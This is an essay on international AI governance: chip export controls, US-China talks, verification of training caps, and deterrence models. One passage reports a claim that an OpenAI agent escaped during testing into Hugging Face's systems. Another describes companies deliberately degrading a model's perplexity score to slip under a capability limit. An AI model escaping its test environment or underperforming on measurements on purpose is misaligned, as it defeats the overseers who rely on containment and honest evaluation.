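By May 2026 the bureau had approved licences for 879,868 chips, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Both companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. If a frontier training run takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, as Barnett estimates, the approved chips could supply at least eight runs at once. The records are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so nobody outside the companies and the government knows how many arrived.

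Other chips reached China without approval. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate that these chips use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If each chip and its share of the cooling draws 1.5 kilowatts, that is about a million chips, far more than the few hundred that Barnett thinks a control system could tolerate.

Chinese firms could get round the controls without smuggling by renting chips that stayed in Malaysia or Singapore. The rule of November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence if a foreign data centre could give Chinese-headquartered firms substantial computing power. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports a cap of 12 million units of processing performance per site or group of linked sites. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so the cap allows roughly 760 of them, too few for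 a frontier training run. The rule also extends licensing to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

*US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the administration announced the rule in the same week that Trump was due to visit China, amid internal divisions over chip sales. Beijing called the rule "economic coercion". On 20 November Trump said that he would not allow data centres to go to other countries at all, but added that he had not briefed his officials. A foreign government that wanted to comply would have had trouble working out what American policy was.

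### A gap of six to nine months

In a letter of 12 November 2026, a group of senators cited estimates that China's best models trail America's by six to nine months. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, so this figure doesn't show that they failed. The House committee says Chinese firms sought 3.4 million chips through legal channels, which they wouldn't have done if they had enough of their own.

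A lead of six to nine months may be very valuable to a US government that wants to stay ahead, but it does little for one that wants nobody to build superintelligence. If American companies stopped at some level of ability and Chinese companies did not, China could reach that level in under a year. The United States would then have to resume development or accept second place, the outcome Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

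The gap may stay small partly because of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" since at least late 2024. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agencies named six firms. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai among them. The agencies said that the firms gained unauthorised access by several routes and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

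China rejected the accusation the next day. Its commerce ministry called distillation a normal technique that American firms also use, including on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry accused the United States of seeking a "computing power monopoly" and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. It also offered talks on AI between equals.

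The two governments disagree about how much distillation contributes to China's AI progress. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that because Chinese firms distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to "technological self-reliance". If Bessent is right, the United States could stop advancing its models without being overtaken, because Chinese developers would soon have nothing better to copy. If Mao is right, an American halt would let China take the lead. Each government's claim therefore weakens its own bargaining position. Both are probably partly right, in which case an American halt would slow Chinese developers without stopping them.

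Cutting off model access would not end the copying either. American firms sell access to millions of customers, and a distiller can pose as one of them. A cut-off also would not affect models whose weights are already public. Khawam (2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*) thinks export controls can still help with those models, but only at the right chokepoints.

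### Does Washington want restraint or a lead?

A dominant enforcer has to be willing as well as strong. In 2026 the US government began to intervene directly in American companies' model releases, which might suggest it is willing.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models, up to 30 days before release. Compliance is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order provides the framework for a workable system but should have been mandatory.

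Ten days later the government showed that it could compel a company without a law written for the purpose. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner anywhere could use the company's new Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models. The department later allowed some organisations to use Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks and to cooperate with the government.

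According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, which is a nonproliferation argument. The letter restricted who could use the models, but Anthropic could still keep them and train better ones. A government worried mainly about losing control of an AI system would have had to intervene during training.

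The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September, comes closer to restraint. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies have agreed under the accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. These obligations are real if the companies keep them, but they are voluntary and cover how companies build advanced AI, not whether they should.

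The evidence suggests that Washington wants to lead in AI and is becoming more interested in doing so safely. The bureau's announcements describe the United States as the "global leader" and state a goal of spreading American technology while keeping it from adversaries. A serious accident or a new administration could lead Washington to use the same powers to limit training. The June episode shows that if an American president decided to stop a domestic company, the company would probably stop within days.

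### An international monopoly

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe two ways a single body could become the only one able to build advanced AI. In de facto hegemony, one country or company gains such a lead that nobody else can catch up. In an International Monopoly, governments deliberately put the most advanced work under an international organisation and share the benefits. The second idea comes from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, which led to the Baruch Plan. The report concluded that inspections alone could never make nuclear energy safe while rival nations ran the plants.

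Their main argument for a monopoly is that it needs less intrusive inspection than a cap on training. A cap lets countries keep large data centres, so inspectors must find out what each one is computing. Under a monopoly, no other country has a data centre large enough to matter, so inspectors only need to track chips and look for large clusters. The organisation holding the monopoly would control the supply of advanced chips and might also keep training methods secret.

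They also argue that if the United States and the European Union pooled their resources, others might see no point in trying to catch up, which would make some enforcement unnecessary. Caps could have the opposite effect by keeping many competitors close together and just short of a dangerous breakthrough, where each has the most to gain by cheating. But the current American lead has not discouraged Chinese developers, so a lead would have to be much larger to deter others.

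*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposes a stricter version, a worldwide moratorium on advanced AI development except at a single facility. This is meant to let staff detect dangerous abilities during training, while they can still stop the run.

Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the 1946 plan failed and that a group of states could capture the organisation and shut others out. Poorer countries would have good reason to distrust it. If even modest AI systems could help someone make biological weapons, governments would need worldwide inspections anyway, which would cancel much of the advantage. They also argue that an international agency would lack the military equipment to dominate anyone, just as an agency of nuclear scientists would have no missiles. This argument is less convincing for AI, because a very capable system could attack through computer networks.

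The paper suggests two safeguards. Governments could put the organisation's data centres where any major power could destroy them in an emergency, or design the chips so that a large training run needs a digital key from each major power. Engineers have not yet shown that such keys would work against a determined state. The paper concludes that it is too early to say whether a monopoly is more feasible than nonproliferation or verified limits.

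### Who would restrain the enforcer?

An American-run system would lack these safeguards. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the United States might have used its brief nuclear monopoly to secure lasting dominance, and they see no reason to assume that the first owner of a transformative AI would show similar restraint. Other states would risk having the enforcer stop their AI development and then continue its own.

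Some invented numbers illustrate why this matters for compliance. Suppose a middle-sized state gains 10 from an American-enforced ban if the United States respects the ban too, and loses 30 if the United States uses its position to dominate. If the state resists by funding its own programme, it loses 2. If the chance of domination is *r*, accepting the ban is worth 10(1 − *r*) − 30*r*, which is better than −2 if *r* is below 30%. If America's lead is so large that domination would be permanent, and the loss is 90 instead of 30, the state accepts only if *r* is below 12%. A larger lead therefore makes the ban easier to enforce but requires other states to trust the enforcer more.

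*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries outside the two leading ones, could build frontier models and must do so to protect its members' sovereignty. Some of its contributors work at institutes in Britain, France and Canada, all American allies. If such a project went ahead, Washington would have to decide whether to supply it with chips.

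The withdrawal of the Anthropic models gave these countries a practical reason to worry. Most plans for restraint offer other states access to advanced models in return for not building their own, much as the NPT offers civilian reactors. In June 2026, foreign customers lost access for nearly three weeks because of an unpublished government letter. Washington did not consult the countries affected. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress there had been no review by other American agencies because none was required. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), members of Congress asked whether the department would use normal rulemaking if it extended such controls to other developers.

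American law is the most obvious check on an American enforcer, but much of the present system avoids it. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that the June order relies on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the government has not published its framework for reviewing models, and that the campaign group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders cannot tell whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An ally that agreed to rely on American models would therefore be accepting rules it could not read.

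A dominant enforcer might also apply the rules selectively. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect powerful states to supply friends with restricted technology and overlook their violations, as Washington did with Pakistan. They also expect companies to push for weaker rules so they can sell, especially once the danger seems to have passed. The West replaced its strict Cold War export controls with a looser arrangement after the Soviet Union collapsed. AI controls have loosened within months, even though the rivalry with China continued.

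### Which parts of the Korean and Taiwanese pattern could be repeated

American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan worked because both depended on the United States, their programmes were detected early and other suppliers cooperated. The same conditions would hold for a secret AI programme in an allied or friendly country. South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the Gulf states would need thousands of imported chips, and a new data centre of that size would be hard to hide from American intelligence. Washington could respond as it did in 1975, with a specific economic penalty and a promise of help, and would not need to threaten the alliance. Few of these states have a frontier programme to give up, and reliable access to American models could give them much of what their own programme would.

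Allies would have less reason to give in if the United States kept racing. South Korean officials complained in 1975 that Washington allowed Japan what it denied them, but they could not object to the United States having its own bombs, because the NPT allowed it to. No treaty gives the United States a similar right to build superintelligence. If the ban were meant to prevent an AI from escaping human control, an ally could fairly ask why an American system would be any safer.

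Washington would also need help from the allies that supply the chip industry, as it needed help from Canada and France in 1975. Those allies would therefore have some influence over the terms. They could, for example, cooperate only if the limits also bound American companies.

Taiwan's record suggests that the United States would have to keep up enforcement for many years. Taiwanese scientists returned to forbidden nuclear work within months of a written promise to stop, and American inspectors were still finding such work eleven years later. A hidden AI project would take less time than a nuclear one and leave less evidence.

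This pattern does not fit China, which can make some of its own chips and retaliate against American pressure. Export controls can raise the price of Chinese AI and delay it, but to make China stop, the United States would have to offer it something, most obviously that American companies would stop too.

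## Could rival powers restrain AI without a dominant enforcer?

The United States leads China in AI by only six to nine months, and neither can make the other stop. The world is therefore already close to multipolar conditions, in which two or more rivals can each build the most advanced AI and none can compel the others. So far the two countries have agreed only to talk. A limit that bound both would depend on how well each could monitor the other and how it could respond to cheating.

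### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed during Trump's visit to China in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described the planned talks as the first official ones devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. Officials then discussed AI during trade consultations just before Xi's state visit to Washington, as Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports.

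After the visit, each government published its own account. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "SI" (super intelligence, the administration's name for all AI) and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is nearly identical, but it schedules the next exchange "in November 2026", where the American text has "by November 2026". It also uses "AI" throughout, although the White House reported that both sides had agreed to use "SI".

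Neither text defines what counts as an incident. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that nobody had explained which events would be serious enough to use the channel. Nearly two months later, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

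Even so, the channel could be useful. CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, points to an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an American agent got into a Chinese network the same way, China might mistake it for an attack, and a quick call could prevent a crisis.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate session. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, but neither Bessent's account nor the Chinese one mentions a session of the dialogue.

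The American and Chinese accounts also differ on what the leaders agreed. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On the Chinese side, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to set AI safety rules together, according to Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). President Biden and Xi had already affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described covers far more decisions, but a rival could hardly check from outside whether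 an officer had really weighed a machine's advice.

None of these agreements limits how powerful a system either country may build. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). In September Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins". Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but consider AI so important for competition that joint action is very difficult (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

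Some specialists recommend keeping the talks deliberately narrow. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend exchanging technical practices and leaving out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, use as a model the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries have discussed dangerous encounters at sea and in the air since 1998. But wider disputes can interrupt such talks. China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

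Divided bureaucracies are another obstacle. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts nine American agencies and offices that help govern advanced AI, but none is clearly responsible for testing models or conducting diplomacy. China has a similar problem. Either government could therefore struggle to keep a promise its leader made sincerely.

### How could a limit be checked?

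If the two governments agreed to cap AI training, each would need to check that the other was complying. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways of checking by how much cooperation they require from the country being checked. Satellites and spies require none, inspectors require permission to enter, and monitoring built into chips requires rules about the hardware.

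Large data centres are easy to find. At 1.5 kilowatts a chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips uses 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, and satellites can see its cooling equipment and power lines. Small data centres are much harder to find. In about a month, a thousand chips of the type Nvidia sold in 2023 could perform 10²⁴ operations, the point at which the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban training. They would draw only 1.5 megawatts, similar to an ordinary factory.

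Timing a chip's replies could help to locate it. A trusted server sends a coded message to the chip, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away and so cannot be in mainland China. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that could locate its chips. The method does not show which building a chip is in, and it cannot locate chips that never reply.

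Inspectors could then visit declared sites and examine a random sample of the chips. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and 5% of them are working on a forbidden run. A sample of 60 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one of those chips. If the run uses only 1% of the chips, inspectors need a sample of about 300 for the same chance. Checking that many chips is a small job, as long as inspectors have a complete list of chips to sample from.

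Inspectors would need records to learn what a chip had been doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights it is training. The developer would give inspectors a log of the whole run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. The inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training to see whether they got the same results. They could then compare the fingerprints from a sample of chips with the declared runs. A fingerprint that matched none of them would be evidence of a secret run.

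Training logs are difficult to use for verification because they contain a company's most valuable secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing a second processor with the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. This processor would check the chip's work and report only whether it followed the rules. Like the X-ray sensor that distinguished two Soviet missiles without revealing how either worked, it could make an agreement safe enough to sign.

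However, both sides would have to trust the device. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Beijing is unlikely to accept American hardware to verify Chinese compliance, and Washington would be just as wary of Chinese hardware. Because China is trying to replace American chips with its own, any device would also have to work on two different families of chips.

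*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, intended to avoid depending on any one method. They are security features inside the chips, two kinds of separate monitoring device attached to the chips, and three methods that rely on people, including protected channels for whistleblowers. If the layers were fully independent and a cheat had a 50% chance of getting past each one, its chance of getting past all six would be under 2%. But Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

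| Method | What it could reveal | How ready it is | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power data | Large data centres | In use | Many small sites, or sites inside other industries |
| Chip registers and location checks | Where known chips are | Partly; software exists but most chips need not use it | Smuggled or home-made chips |
| Inspections of declared sites | How many chips are there and who uses them | Possible within months, if governments agreed | Undeclared sites |
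| Records of training runs | Whether a run kept to the limit | Researchers have worked out the method but nobody has tried it between rivals | False logs, unless chips save fingerprints |
| Devices on or beside chips | Forbidden work, without exposing secrets | Mostly unbuilt | Tampering |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Secret projects | In use, but governments protect few sources abroad | Small, loyal teams |

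Defectors may be the best check on an undeclared AI project. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet germ programme from a defector, after satellites had failed to reveal it. This check could weaken as AI systems take over research, because secret projects would need fewer staff and so have fewer potential defectors.

### What should the limit measure?

Verification also requires something measurable. Compute is the easiest quantity to count, but better algorithms steadily reduce the amount a dangerous model needs. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested limiting ability instead. They proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits on how far models' abilities may exceed people's, and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports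 that they suggested perplexity as the measure.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before, and a lower score is better. At each step, the model gives a probability to each possible next word. If the words that actually came next in a four-word passage had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model was on average as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words.

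The measure is appealing because a company can easily compute a single number for any language model, without writing an exam on which the next model will get a perfect score. It also allows a comparison with people. In 1951, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured how well people predicted English by having them guess a text letter by letter.

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, answered four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. This training can make a model a much better programmer without making it better at predicting text, so a company at the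 limit could keep improving its models that way.

A limit is especially vulnerable to gaming, because a company near it would want its model to score badly. The company could easily make the model worse at predicting ordinary prose without necessarily harming its ability to write code or plan an attack. The inspectors could keep their test passages secret, but they could not easily tell whether a poor score was deliberate or a normal side effect of training.

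Tests of what a model can do are also harder to use between governments. American law can require an American company to let an auditor run its model, but a Chinese inspector would need access to the same model, which Washington wants to keep from China. A rival can count chips without touching a model, but learns little about what the model can do. A treaty might therefore need a compute limit that foreign inspectors can check, and ability tests that each government runs at home to decide when to lower the limit. The two governments would have to trust each other's tests, or else lower the limit on a fixed schedule.

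### Would the threat to withdraw be enough?

The simplest substitute for a dominant enforcer is the threat to withdraw from the deal if the other side cheats. The repeated-game condition shows how much the threat's effectiveness depends on the size of the cheater's head start. With the earlier payoffs (3 for mutual restraint, 5 for cheating unnoticed, 1 for an open race), a government holds back if *d*ᵏ is at least 2/(5 − *W*), where *d* is the weight it gives to the next period, *k* is the number of periods before cheating is discovered, and *W* is the cheater's payoff in each period after that.

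| What the cheat gets after discovery (*W*) | *d* needed if discovery takes 1 period | *d* needed if it takes 4 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no lasting lead) | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 3 or more | No value is enough | No value is enough |

If cheating brings no lasting lead, the threat to withdraw can deter a government with a *d* of 0.9 even when cheating takes six periods to discover. If the lead is worth 2.5, discovery can take no more than two periods, and if it is worth 3 or more, the threat fails completely.

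The table treats the lead as fixed, but a longer secret project should produce a bigger one. Suppose *W* starts at 1 and rises by 0.5 for every period the cheating goes unnoticed. A government then holds back only if *d* is at least 0.57 when discovery takes one period, 0.82 when it takes two and 0.93 when it takes three. After four periods, *W* reaches 3 and no government holds back. Slow detection therefore both postpones the punishment and weakens it.

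Governments do not know *W* in advance, and even a small chance of a huge prize can make cheating worthwhile. If a cheat sees a 10% chance of a decisive advantage worth 21 in every later period, and otherwise expects an open race worth 1, its average is 3 and reciprocity fails. Fear of losing control has the opposite effect. If the cheat also sees a 10% chance that the secret system escapes and leaves it with −19 in every period, the average falls back to 1. A government that shared the fears of many AI researchers would therefore be far easier to hold to a deal than one that thought them exaggerated, with the same inspectors.

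Ending the whole agreement over one suspicious data centre would be reckless. A more usable deal would let each side raise its own limits by a set amount while a dispute lasted, though this would also reduce the penalty for cheating.

### Could they police other countries together?

The United States and China could also jointly enforce restraint on everyone else, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons. Their interests overlap most here. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said after the September summit that the two leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). According to China's list of outcomes from that summit, both leaders also agreed that Iran should keep its promise not to develop nuclear weapons, so the idea of joint pressure on a third country is familiar to both.

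The United States and China also have the means to enforce a rule together. Few other countries could train a frontier model without chips from one of them or from America's allies. If Washington and Beijing each refused to supply a country that broke the rule, and neither helped a country that the other was pressing, the violator would have almost nowhere else to get chips. At present each has a reason to do the opposite. The November 2026 American rule on foreign data centres is meant to keep countries such as Malaysia from renting computing power to Chinese firms, and Beijing would gain friends in those countries by selling them Chinese chips.

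Chinese companies also publish the weights of some of their best models, so other countries can use advanced AI without training their own. Joint enforcement would require Beijing to restrict those releases, but MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep open-source policy out of the talks.

The larger limitation is that joint enforcement, like any plan that only denies AI to others, does not restrain the enforcers. Their own companies are the most likely to lose control of a powerful system.

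### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, relies on a harsher threat. It argues that if one state made an aggressive bid for dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin with spying, move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and eventually bomb the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already in this position, and suggest making it more stable by building data centres away from cities, agreeing on how attacks would escalate, and allowing some inspection.

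Sabotage could deter cheating where withdrawal fails, because it can take away the cheat's lead. Suppose a secret lead would be worth 4 in every period, and successful sabotage would return the cheat to an open race worth 1. If sabotage works with probability *s*, the cheat expects 4 − 3*s*. That drops below 3 when *s* is more than one-third, and a government with a *d* of 0.9 that expects discovery after one period will hold back if *s* is above about 41%. Neither side has to dominate the other for this to work, since each needs only a fair chance of reaching one target.

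Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubt that governments would have such a good chance to sabotage a rival's AI project, or that they would take it. In a nuclear attack, the missiles are visible and retaliation is nearly certain. With AI, a government would have to judge from outside how close a rival was to a decisive lead, then decide whether to risk a war to delay it. David Abecassis, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), adds that the trigger for sabotage has to be something a rival can see early enough to act on. If states wait until AI systems are improving themselves, they may be too late.

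Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a threat can deter without being certain, and that spies can learn a good deal about a few large companies. Both points are reasonable, but uncertainty also raises the risk of attacking a rival that has done nothing wrong, and nuclear history suggests that leaders are reluctant to strike a strong enemy based on a forecast. President Johnson's advisers thought that attacking China's bomb programme was too risky, even though China was far weaker then than it is now. Israel and the United States did bomb Iran, which could not retaliate in kind, but the attack left inspectors knowing less about Iran's uranium.

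Threatening sabotage also makes inspection harder. An inspector needs a list of data centres with their power supplies and chip counts, and so does a saboteur. A state that expects attack will disperse its chips, bury them and refuse inspectors, which lengthens *k* for everyone. The threat is probably most useful as an unstated backstop to an agreement, since making it the main instrument would give each side good reason to hide its chips.

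### Would China sign and cheat?

The most common American objection to any such deal is that China would sign it, cheat, and overtake companies that kept their word. There is some evidence for this. In September 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. The security firm FireEye found that Chinese intrusions fell, but the decline had begun a year before the agreement, and by late 2018 a senior National Security Agency official said China was breaking it. Chinese companies also face less scrutiny from journalists, courts and their own staff than American ones do.

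The 2015 agreement, however, had no inspectors and limited an activity nobody could count. The Soviet Union similarly broke the ban on germ weapons, which had no means of verification, but mostly kept to limits on silos and submarines, which satellites could see. This suggests refusing a deal that relies on China's word, but not ruling out every deal.

A second reply is that China lacks the chips to cheat on a large scale. Bessent, defending the administration's controls, said that China is probably many years behind in building its own. But the chips that have already reached China without approval are probably enough for several frontier training runs. An agreement would have to begin with a count of these chips, and any that China left out would be hard to find.

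Beijing has the same worry about Washington, with some reason. The prospect of an open race deters cheating, but it deters the side that expects to win less than the side that expects to lose. If an open race is worth 2 to the United States and 0.5 to China, the other payoffs stay the same, and cheating is discovered after one period, the United States needs a *d* of 0.67 to hold back, while China needs only 0.44. China might value successful cheating more highly, because it would gain the lead instead of extending it. Raising its *T* from 5 to 6 lifts its threshold to 0.55, which is still below the American one.

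China's potential gain from cheating depends on how long it would take to catch up. Suppose American companies stop while China is eight months behind, and a hidden Chinese project, short of chips and staff, moves at half the normal speed. It would catch up after 16 months. If American companies needed four months to restart, inspectors and spies would have about a year to find the project. They would have much less time if it had already started in secret, or if better algorithms let a small cluster do the work of a large one.
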